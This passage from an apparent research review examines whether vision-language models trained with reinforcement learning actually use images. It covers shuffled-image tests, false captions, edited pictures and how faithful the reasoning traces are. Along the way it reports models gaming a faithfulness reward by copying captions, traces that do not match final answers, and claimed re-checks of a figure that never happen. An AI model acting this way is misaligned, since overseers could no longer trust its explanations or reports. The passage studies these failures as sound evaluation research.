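
"Hallucinated" is also a misleading name because nobody checks whether the claim is false. If the real scan and the shuffled one both show a healthy liver, a model can describe the liver accurately in its trace and answer correctly both times, and the trace will still count toward the rate.

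Cohere Labs Community gives an example where the claim really was unfounded. The team asked whether a liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal scan. The version trained without images noted that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, then called the liver normal anyway. The version trained with images had the lowest image sensitivity, but it behaved best in this one case because it declined to give a firm answer.

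### Hiding the images during training

The medical comparison used already trained models whose training data differed in other ways besides whether it included images. Ye and colleagues controlled for this better by training the same model on the same questions and changing only what accompanied them. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems.

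| What came with each training question | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| A text description of the diagram | 17.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |
| A grey image | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |

Training on grey images produced more than half of the gain that training on real diagrams produced, and 78% of it for the 7-billion-parameter model. A rise in a visual benchmark score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model's visual perception has improved.

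Even after training on grey images, the model showed most of its improvement only when given the real diagrams, so the improvement is not evidence that it learned to ignore them. It had probably become better at solving a problem once it had read the diagram, though its ability to read diagrams may have changed little.

To test separately how well the model reads diagrams, the team made 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question about a named point, but the point is in a different place in each, so the correct answers differ. The model scores only if it gets both right. After 100 training steps with real diagrams, the score had risen by 1.8 points, less than the team had decided in advance to count as a change.

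Two longer runs, of 400 steps each with real diagrams, also updated the vision encoder. Accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the score on the paired plots fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. This is the most direct evidence that RLVR can improve benchmark accuracy while weakening grounding, though the loss is small and comes from two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Training does not always cause this loss, since ordinary training on real diagrams raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the plots by 3.5 points.

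Three runs trained on grey images each lost about 50 pairs that the original model had solved, mostly the same ones. All three runs were wrong on 40 of the plots in those pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39. At least one model trained with real diagrams also gave that answer on 29 of those 39. The training images can't be the source of these errors. More likely, RLVR strengthened tendencies that the model already had.

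### Seeing, passing on what was seen, and reasoning

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, tried to locate the improvement by splitting visual reasoning into three abilities. They call their method "Frankenstein-style" because it includes building new models from the layers of old ones. They used three public training recipes based on Qwen models, each of which first trains on worked examples and then applies RLVR. The scores measure the following:

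- **Vision** is the share of everyday image questions that a model gets right with the real image and wrong with a black one.
- **Vision-to-reasoning** is the share of mathematical image questions that it gets right both with the real image and with a black image plus a written description of the real one.
- **Reasoning** is accuracy on mathematics problems without images.

| Recipe | Vision, before → after RLVR | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
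|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only vision-to-reasoning improved in all three recipes. Reasoning improved in two, while vision improved in one and fell in two.

The scores don't separate the abilities as well as their names suggest. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with the images, and still gets 30 of those 70 right when each image is replaced with a black one, giving it a vision score of 40. If training raises the two numbers to 72 and 37, the score drops to 35, even though the model's vision may be unchanged and only its guessing may have improved. Conversely, better mathematics alone would raise the vision-to-reasoning score. The table is consistent with RLVR improving reasoning and leaving vision roughly unchanged.

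The layer experiments support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues copied the middle and late layers of each RLVR model into its predecessor, vision-to-reasoning rose by 3 to 5 points and reasoning by 1 to 4, while vision fell in two of the three recipes. Their figures also show that most of the improvement remained when the late layers were frozen during RLVR, although they report that freezing eliminates the gains. Vision-to-reasoning was 21 before RLVR, 29 after it and 27 with the late layers frozen, and reasoning was 26, 34 and 34.

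In all three recipes, RLVR also increased attention from reasoning tokens to the image in later layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply teaches models to ignore the image. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found the same increase in models that learned to act in four interactive environments. Those models also became better at answering visual questions about their surroundings. Their language layers held more readable information than before training, while the vision encoder held about the same amount. An agent that has to act on what it sees may have fewer chances to succeed by guessing, which could explain why training helped.

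### False captions and false starts

Another way to test whether a model depends on the image is to pair the image with false text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, does this with simple questions about counting and spatial relations. In the wrong-caption test, a false description comes before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs" for a picture with a different number of chairs. In the wrong-reasoning test, the model has to continue its own reasoning trace after a false observation has been placed at the start.

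The team tested five open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. Both kinds of false text lowered their accuracy substantially. Adding a short hedge after the caption, such as "but I could be wrong", recovered part of the loss. Accuracy usually fell when the team added an "I'm not sure" option, which no model chose more than 13% of the time on average in any test.

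Three closed models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open models. The team concludes that the weakness comes from how developers of open models use RLVR, not from the task itself. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers could write the false start directly into an open model's trace but could only instruct a closed model to begin with it. The closed models also differ from the open ones in many ways besides their use of RLVR. None of the studies of RLVR's effect on grounding tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

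A model can read an image correctly and still give an answer based on a false caption. One picture showed four bananas under the caption "This is an image with zero bananas." In its reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four bananas, but it treated the caption as the premise of a logic puzzle and answered zero.

Zhao and colleagues also measured faithfulness, counting a response as faithful if its final answer matched the conclusion of its trace, as judged by another model, Qwen3-32B. This is a narrower test than whether the trace reflects what determined the answer. The open models that best withstood false text had the most mismatches. In one case, SpaceR continued a trace that began with false text, concluded that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture, and then gave the correct answer, "bottom right". Such a response counts as unfaithful, but its answer may be better grounded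 in the image than an answer that follows a false trace.

Because the five models had different training histories, the team also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it at intervals. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. The training set had about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting, and some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. During training, accuracy rose but faithfulness generally fell, so the trace became a worse explanation of the answer. Accuracy also rose in the tests with false captions and false starts, so this experiment gives little reason to think that RLVR made the model rely more on text. Results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than they did when the training data changed.

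The team tried two remedies. The first added captions or opening thoughts, half of them true and half false, to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. With this training, the model's accuracy under false captions came close to its normal level, but it improved less with false opening thoughts, and faithfulness still declined. The second rewarded a correct answer only if the judge found that the trace agreed with it. This kept the trace consistent with the answer, but the model relied too heavily on misleading text.

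Combining the remedies made training unstable. In one example, the question was what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and the caption wrongly said celery sticks. The model trained with both remedies copied the caption, while the one trained only with added captions wrote its own description of the picture and correctly answered carrot sticks. The reward helps to explain the copying, because it compares the trace with the answer but not with the image. A copied caption always produces a trace that matches the answer, and half the captions were true. Copying therefore earns more reward on average whenever the model's own reading of the image gives a correct and consistent response less than half the time.

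### Rewards for depending on the image

A more direct remedy is to pay the model for using the image. In their follow-up, Zafar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the reward

r = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes when a similar image replaces the real one

The replacement is the most similar image in the training pool with a different recorded answer. The table compares the resulting model, CORAL, with the original on the same 400 questions as before.

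| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real images | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy without images | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 0.128 | 0.165 |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 30.2% |
| Right only with the real image | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| Right only with the shuffled image | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The gain in accuracy is statistically significant, but there is little sign that it comes from better grounding. Accuracy rose by 16 points without images and by 7 with them. The model changed its answer less often when the image was shuffled, which is the opposite of what the reward was meant to achieve. The visual reliance score rose, but not significantly, and only because CORAL was right only with the shuffled image on far fewer questions than before (last two rows). It was also right only with the real image on fewer questions. CORAL had also trained on data from three of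 the four benchmarks, a problem the paper acknowledges.

The design of the reward may be part of the cause. A wrong answer receives 0.5 if it changes and nothing if it stays the same, so the reward favors changing the answer even when both answers are wrong. The matching rule also compares the recorded answers of two images, apparently without requiring that they answer the same question. Some pairs have a similarity of 1.00, which suggests that the same picture may appear twice with different questions. The model would then receive a bonus for giving two different answers to the same question about the same picture.

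Zhang and Liao work at the level of single tokens. They measure a token's visual dependency by hiding 60% of the image's patches and comparing the model's predictions:

S = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / P′(v))

Here P(v) is the probability that the next token is v with the full image, P′(v) is its probability with the masked image, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. S is zero when the mask makes no difference. The method combines S and the model's uncertainty into a score for each token, then lowers the advantage of tokens whose score would be unusual in correct attempts at the same question. Annotators examined 200 such tokens from failed attempts and traced 68.5% to perception errors, so the method seems to find where the model misreads the image.

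With this change, GRPO's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 43.9% to 47.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 58.3% to 60.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper includes no tests of the trained models with images removed or swapped, so the gain could come from better reasoning rather than better use of the image. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) offers somewhat better evidence for a related method, which adds a term to the training objective to encourage responses that depend on the image. It reports larger gains on problems that depend more on vision, and fewer perception errors.

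Other methods check the trace against the image, which the Apple team's faithfulness reward did not do. In *Faithful GRPO* (2026), a judge model receives the image and marks each visual sentence of the trace as correct or incorrect. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) penalises the specific words that describe something absent from the image. These rewards discourage false descriptions, but a model can describe an image accurately and still take its answer from the question's wording.

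Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, found that rewarding only the outcome could lead a video model to stop using the video. Xu varied the strength of a penalty for ungrounded answers and found that it controlled whether this shortcut formed and whether training could later undo it.

### Changing the questions instead of the reward

The best evidence that RLVR can teach a model to use the image comes from an experiment that changed the questions and kept the reward almost as simple as before. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it before reading its position. Each plot is paired with another that has the same question. In some pairs the point moves and the answer changes, in others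 a different point becomes the lowest, and in the rest the picture changes but the answer doesn't. Without the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B earned the reward for correctness on only 0.3% of attempts.

The model trained on plots with 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new plots with 20. Accuracy on this test rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. The model's accuracy at reading the position of a named point, a task it was not trained on, rose from 62% to 95%.

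The controls make this result more convincing than the gains from the special rewards. When the team replaced the test plots with grey images, accuracy fell to zero, so the trained model was using the plots. When the team trained the model on grey images and tested it on real plots, it gained almost nothing by step 30, so the skill came from seeing the plots during training. On Geometry3K, by contrast, training on grey images had produced most of the gain at this model size.

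In another run, the team showed the model the same plots and kept the reward and amount of training the same, but added a caption that gave away the answer. The gain shrank by nearly two thirds. The skill carried over to coordinate tasks that the team had built separately, but coordinate plots are much simpler than photographs or medical scans. Photographs and scans also make it harder to write questions that a model can't guess and to produce a twin image whose correct answer is known.

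## Whether grounding fails more than reasoning on unfamiliar inputs

Which ability fails first depends on what is unfamiliar. When a picture contradicts common knowledge, models often answer with what is usually true instead of what the picture shows, even if the question needs almost no reasoning. Models can also read an ordinary picture about as well as usual but reach the wrong conclusion when the question uses an unusual rule. Most of the relevant experiments measured only one of the two abilities, so they don't show which declines more.

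### What would count as evidence

To show that grounding fails more, a study needs four scores: reasoning and grounding, each on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Take an invented model.

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Grounding | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

Grounding fell by 21 points more than reasoning. This is a dissociation only if the two tests are comparable, and they may not be.

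Unfamiliar inputs may make one test harder for people as well as models. For example, the inputs might be street scenes at night, with reasoning questions that use the number on a large bus and grounding questions about small signs in the distance. People can't read the signs in the dark either, so a drop in grounding accuracy is little evidence about how the model uses images. Removing the image is the extreme case, since it leaves nothing to see. It helps to test people on the same pictures and to ask both kinds of question about the same part of each picture.

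Equal losses can also produce different percentage-point drops on the two tests. Suppose a shift cuts a model's odds of a correct answer to a third on every test. A score of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) falls to 50%, while a score of 95% (19 to 1) falls only to 86%. The model looks more robust on the easier test, even though its odds fell by the same factor on both. In the invented example, an equal loss would have taken reasoning from 80% to 57%. It fell only to 76%, so unequal starting scores don't explain that result. If the grounding questions have yes/no answers, guessing scores about 50%, so a model already at that level has little room to fall further.

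### A limit on the overall loss

Oh and colleagues derive a mathematical limit on how much a shift can cost a model. They start from mutual information, which measures how much a response reveals about the input that produced it:

mutual information = H(all responses) − average H(responses to one input)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a mutual information of zero, because its answers don't depend on the picture or the question.

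Mutual information is hard to compare across subjects. If correct answers about everyday photographs vary more than correct answers about X-rays, even a perfect model will have a lower value on the X-rays. The team therefore defines effective mutual information (EMI):

EMI = mutual information of the model's responses − mutual information of the correct responses

Suppose a model's value is 2.0 on photographs and 1.0 on X-rays, while the correct responses have values of 2.3 and 1.2. The model's EMI is then −0.3 on photographs and −0.2 on X-rays, so it comes slightly closer to the ideal on X-rays, even though its raw value there is half as large.

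The theorem limits the loss, which is EMI on familiar inputs minus EMI on shifted ones:

loss ≤ Ĥ × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8 × Δ^(1/4)

- D_image and D_text measure how far the shifted pictures and the shifted wording differ from the familiar ones. Each is zero when there is no difference.
- Ĥ is the greatest uncertainty for any single input, adding the uncertainty of the correct response to that of the model's response.
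- Δ limits how far the model's overall mix of responses departs from the correct mix, on familiar and shifted inputs together.

Under this formula, a model's performance can drop more when the pictures or wording move further from the training data, and when its responses match the correct ones poorly. The formula assumes that the relationships among pictures, questions and correct answers stay the same, but a longer version adds terms for changes in them.

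The team tested the simpler version on 61 shifts. Of these, 34 were synthetic and combined blurred or frosted pictures with questions containing typing errors or replaced words. The other 27 were natural and combined photographs of increasing difficulty with questions in six other languages. Across four models, the correlation between the estimated loss and the estimated limit was 0.75 for the synthetic shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones. EMI had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.79 with how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answer to a reference answer.

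These results are good evidence that larger shifts cause larger losses, at least in the LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT models tested, which are old and small by current standards. The limit is loose, because a Δ of only 0.01 adds 2.5 to it, more than the model's entire mutual information in the example above.

The theorem does not predict that grounding fails before reasoning. It treats pictures and wording alike, and EMI measures how responses relate to both together. A model that answers "yellow" to every question about bananas gets some credit because its answers depend on the question, even if it ignores the pictures. Oh and colleagues note that one could split the measure between the two inputs, but they analyze only the total. They also leave to future work shifts caused by misleading correlations, where a language prior should cause the most errors.

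### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on pictures edited to make the expected answer wrong. The edits gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to Adidas-style logos, removed stars from national flags and added rows to chessboards. The models then answered neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

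All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the VLMBias benchmark, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what common knowledge would suggest. Accuracy was 2.1% on animals and 2.3% on game boards. The overall average is higher because it includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, half of them unedited, on which the models scored about 51%. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

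More recent models still do badly on this test. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) ran four of the test's counting tasks on 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported average scores of 3.6% on animals and 25.9% on flags.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, with 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. Most of the counts were small so that errors would reflect expectations more than difficulty with counting. The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off.

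| Study | Ordinary pictures | Edited pictures | Answers on edited pictures that match expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| Alam, 14 models, four tasks from the same test | not reported | 11.6% | 76.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |

Both the pictures and the models differ between rows, so the higher score in the last row does not measure progress. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

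Difficulty doesn't explain the fall in *CounterCount*. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones after seeing each for a few seconds. These scores are majority votes of 25 people, so a typical individual probably scored lower, but the edits didn't confuse most of them. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual number, so they weren't miscounting at random. Missing parts were harder for the models to notice than extra ones. They gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when a part was removed, such as one of a dog's legs, and in 22% to 36% when one was added.

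These studies don't show that grounding gets worse on unfamiliar pictures. A model may have answered without using the legs in either image, and been right about the ordinary dog only because dogs usually have four. In that case, its grounding was equally poor on both pictures, and the edit only made the problem visible.

The expectation also comes largely from the picture rather than the wording. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" with "animal", the results barely changed. A model apparently recognises a parrot and recalls how many legs parrots have. The shuffled-image test could miss this failure, because a model shown a dog instead of a parrot will change its answer from two to four and appear to use the image well.

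Accuracy also varies widely by subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 85.1% of questions about edited pictures in the industry category, 31.5% in the medical category and 15.1% in counting. In all three, most of its wrong answers were the ones prior knowledge would suggest.

### Whether the model has the information it needs

Vo and colleagues tested whether the extra leg gets lost in the vision encoder of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the encoder's output to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The probe was right 95% of the time, and one trained on the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time. The full model was right only 50% of the time, which is chance, and answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals.

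The team concludes that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it. The result fits that explanation, but the classifier may have learned something other than counting. An image generator added the fifth legs, and it may have left traces that a classifier trained on thousands of such pictures could detect. The model also counted poorly in general, scoring only 66% when asked to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task where prior knowledge doesn't interfere.

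*CounterCount* offers a different kind of evidence that models have the information but underuse it. Strengthening attention to the counted parts raised average accuracy on the edited pictures by 3.3 points across 14 open models. This small gain may be overstated, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the counted parts.

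Turning on reasoning also helped a little, raising accuracy on the edited pictures by 3.8 points for four open models. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning traces got longer and then declined, while the share of answers matching common knowledge kept falling. The longest traces therefore had more mistakes of other kinds, perhaps because models write more when the things in a picture are hard to count. Neither result suggests that reasoning makes models rely more on common knowledge.

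### Removing one shape from a diagram

*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2025), a student project by Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues at ETH Zurich, tests recognition and relationships on the same altered pictures. It covers one small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The pictures contain two to five coloured shapes, some joined by arrows. The team drew a second version of each picture with one shape or one relationship removed.

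| Question about | Original picture | One element removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of shapes | 96.7% | 74.1% | −22.6 |
| Where an arrow points | 92.1% | 76.4% | −15.7 |
| Whether a shape of a given type and colour is present | 99.5% | 99.3% | −0.2 |
| Whether a colour is present | 96.8% | 97.4% | +0.6 |
| Which objects are connected | 51.2% | 50.3% | −0.9 |
| Whether a type of shape is present | 80.6% | 82.5% | +1.9 |
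| The position of one shape relative to another | 61.8% | 64.5% | +2.7 |

The paper gives the two large falls as 23% and 17%, which are relative to the original scores.

Geetha and colleagues interpret the large falls as a sign that the model mixes vision with internal biases, which take over when a picture changes. They interpret the steady scores as a sign that it does not use vision at all. On this reading, every possible result counts against grounding, whether the score falls or holds steady.

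The meaning of these results depends on whether the answer key describes the altered picture or the original. If it describes the altered picture, a model that uses the image should keep its score. Its 99.3% on shapes of a given type and colour would then be evidence of good grounding, because a model that ignored the image could hardly answer correctly whether it contained a green square. If the key still describes the original, using the image should lower the score, so the fall in counting would show that the model was using it.

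Neither an updated answer key nor the old one explains all the scores in the table. If the key was updated, the fall in counting is puzzling, because removing one shape from a four-shape picture leaves an ordinary three-shape picture. The steady scores on colour are puzzling if the old key was used, because removing the only green shape should change the answer. Counting how often the model gave the original number and how often it gave the new one would help to show which key was used.

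The study gives no evidence that either ability is more fragile than the other. Scores fell by an average of 5.1 points on the four recognition questions and 4.6 points on the three questions about relationships.

### False premises about lookalike objects

Textual shifts can make an input unfamiliar even when the photograph is ordinary. Examples include the misleading captions in the Apple team's experiments and questions that assume something is in the photograph when it isn't. For *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose 258 everyday photographs and paired an object in each with an absent lookalike. For example, a newspaper held by a person on a bench was paired with a magazine. The researchers asked four questions about each photograph.

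They tested ten models from the Qwen, Seed, Gemma and Llama families, and ran five of them, all Qwen or Seed models, both with and without reasoning. The table shows the averages for those five.

| Question | Correct response | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is an unrelated absent object? | It isn't there | 84.7% | 74.4% |
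| Where is the magazine? | It isn't there | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning barely changed recognition but made the models much more likely to accept a false premise. In reasoning mode, more than two thirds of the errors on the last question came from photographs where the same model had correctly answered that the lookalike was absent. In one trace, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. It identified that there was no licence plate, concluded that it had to answer anyway, and substituted a "For Rent" sign.

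This is a failure of grounding, because the image doesn't support the final claim, but neither poor visual perception nor a lack of attention to the relevant area is the main cause. In 50 matched pairs of questions, the model's attention to the real object while writing its answer was 17% higher per token when the question contained a false premise than when it only asked whether an object was present.

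Some of these errors are understandable, since a person asked whether "the magazine" is in the upper or lower half of the picture might reasonably assume that the speaker meant the newspaper. This explanation doesn't apply to the unrelated objects, but reasoning still lowered accuracy on them in four of the five models. It raised the accuracy of the fifth, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 81.4% to 87.2%.

The scores also depend on how the judge grades borderline answers. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced the original judge, Seed-2.0-Lite's score without reasoning on the last question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, because Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the premise and then gave a position anyway. Wang and colleagues regraded only the runs without reasoning, so it is unclear how much a stricter judge would change the comparison. The two Qwen3-VL comparisons also use separately trained versions of each model, which may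 differ in other ways besides whether they reason. Still, the fall on the last question occurred in all five models and ranged from 14 to 38 points.

### Ordinary pictures with reversed rules

Alam's main experiment, VLM-Fix, shows the opposite pattern, in which the model still reads the image well but fails at reasoning. It uses finished boards from noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. The prompt explains either the usual rule or its reverse (for example, a player with three in a row loses) and asks who won or lost. The boards are the same under both rules, so the images are no harder to read when the rule is reversed.

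Alam also asked directly about the boards, for example which player had more pieces. In other versions, the prompt replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM. The table gives the average scores for 14 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Version of the question | Usual rule | Reversed rule | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the board | 71.0% | 68.8% | 2.2 points |
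| Who won or lost? | 67.1% | 52.5% | 14.6 points |
| Who is KAP or POM? | 65.4% | 63.1% | 2.3 points |
| The same, with KAP defined as a good outcome and POM as a bad one | 66.2% | 53.5% | 12.7 points |
| Who won or lost, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.0% | 74.1% | 10.9 points |

Reasoning scores fell 12.4 points more than board-reading scores. This comparison avoids the main problems with the invented example because both questions concern the same boards, have the same chance level and start from similar scores. When the prompt used made-up words, models applied the reversed rule almost as well as the usual one. They did worse only when the prompt associated it with winning and losing, so the drop can't be explained by the reversed rule simply being harder to follow.

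The failure also occurs without images. When Alam typed the boards out as text, reversing the rule still lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 58.6%. Stronger models handled the change better, but not perfectly. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model to improve, from 66.8% to 71.7%.

Training can make this worse. When Alam trained small Qwen2.5-VL models on only one of the rules, with either RLVR or worked answers, they improved on that rule but fell below their original accuracy on the other. Under this kind of shift, a model can therefore lose reasoning ability without its scores on the training rule dropping. Training on both rules in two of the games, however, improved accuracy on the other two.

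### The missing comparison

VLM-Fix changes the rule but keeps the picture the same. None of the experiments above keeps the rule the same and measures both abilities on a matched scale as the pictures become less familiar. The pairs in *CounterCount* would suit such a test. Researchers could show a model a five-legged dog and ask how many pairs of boots the dog needs, once with the number of legs stated in the question and once without. If accuracy fell only when the model had to count the legs itself, the problem would be grounding. If it fell in both cases, the model would also be struggling to reason about an unusual animal.

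The newest models would be good candidates for testing whether grounding fails more than reasoning, because they start from similar scores on ordinary tests. Roboflow, a computer vision company, updated its *Object Counting Benchmark* in November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3% on it, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 88.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% at its high reasoning setting. On Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.9%, and GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 92.3%. None of the studies of edited pictures, false premises or reversed rules tested these models, so the scores on unfamiliar inputs needed to show a dissociation are missing.

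## Whether an explanation or a confidence score shows that the image was used

People who use or audit a vision-language model usually see only its answer, sometimes with a reasoning trace or a confidence score. All three can look convincing when the model has not used the image, as the mirages recorded by Asadi and colleagues show. Zafar and colleagues likewise found that a trace describing the image did not indicate that the answer depended on the image. Checking a trace against the image can expose false descriptions but can't show that a true description affected the answer, and a stated confidence is even weaker evidence that the model used the image.

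### Checking each step of a trace

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, use a second model to check whether a trace describes the image correctly. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, works in four stages:

1. It writes its own description of the image.
2. It splits the trace into steps.
3. It labels each step as perception ("the sign is red") or reasoning ("so the car must stop").
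4. It marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception steps that the judge marks as unfaithful.

On 300 traces, the judge agreed closely with two human annotators from the team on the number of perception steps (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on the number of unfaithful ones (0.69). The comparison used only the counts for each trace, so marking the wrong step would not lower the agreement score if the total was right.

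The team then corrected the traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the first unfaithful step, and the original model rewrote it in up to three attempts and continued from there. The table shows the results for four open 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on MMVP, a benchmark of 300 questions about visual details.

| Model | Unfaithful perception rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
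| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

Before correction, OpenVLThinker had the highest rate of unfaithful steps and the highest accuracy, while MM-Eureka had the lowest rate and the lowest accuracy. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a more faithful trace doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

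The corrections test the link within a single model, with mixed results. ThinkLite-VL gained most on HallusionBench, where its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3% as its unfaithful rate fell from 22.0% to 7.9%. But when Qwen2.5-VL-72B instead of Claude did the flagging on MMVP, ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, and its accuracy fell 3 points. Some of the gains with Claude may therefore come from a stronger model pointing out mistakes, though a 3-point drop on 300 questions could also be chance.

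*Seeing Through the Chain* seems to contradict the weak link between traces and answers. In its tests of MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision, hallucination-free traces almost always led to hallucination-free answers, and most answers that followed a trace with hallucinations also contained them. But it used CHAIR, which counts objects that a description mentions but the picture doesn't contain, whereas Uppaal and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers as right or wrong.

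Both findings can be true because a description tends to repeat what the trace has already listed, while a multiple-choice answer can be right despite a mistake in the trace. If the trace includes a dog that isn't in the image, the dog is likely to appear in the description too. But if the trace counts three cyclists beside a red bus when there are two, the model can still correctly answer that the bus is red. The model can also describe everything in the image accurately and then reason badly.

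Suppose 80 of 100 traces are accurate and 20 contain a false statement. The final answer might avoid invented objects after 78 of the accurate traces and 6 of the inaccurate ones, but be correct after 50 of the accurate traces and 12 of the inaccurate ones. Trace accuracy would then appear strongly related to avoiding invented objects (98% against 30%) and barely related to being correct (63% against 60%).

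Neither method tests whether a true statement came from the image or from the model's language prior.

### Whether a model that promises to look again does so

Reasoning traces often contain remarks such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested these remarks by changing the image at that moment:

1. The model answers a question about image A and writes a trace.
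2. The researchers add a remark about checking the figure to the end of the trace.
3. They replace A with image B, which looks similar but has a different correct answer. The model processes the whole input afresh, so only the text still reflects A.
4. The model continues its response.

A model that looks at the image again should detect, for example, that a 60° angle is now 50°, and correct its answer. The team made 800 pairs of images from four benchmarks, mostly mathematical. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the difference in every pair.

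The table compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to write long reasoning traces before answering. The last column shows the reasoning model's loss divided by the instruction-tuned model's loss.

| Models | Instruction-tuned, normal → after swap | Reasoning, normal → after swap | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% | 1.8 |
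| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5% → 49.6% | 81.1% → 26.6% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% | 2.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% | 1.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4% → 21.4% | 69.8% → 27.4% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OpenVLThinker-7B | 48.6% → 29.4% | 50.4% → 28.6% | 1.1 |
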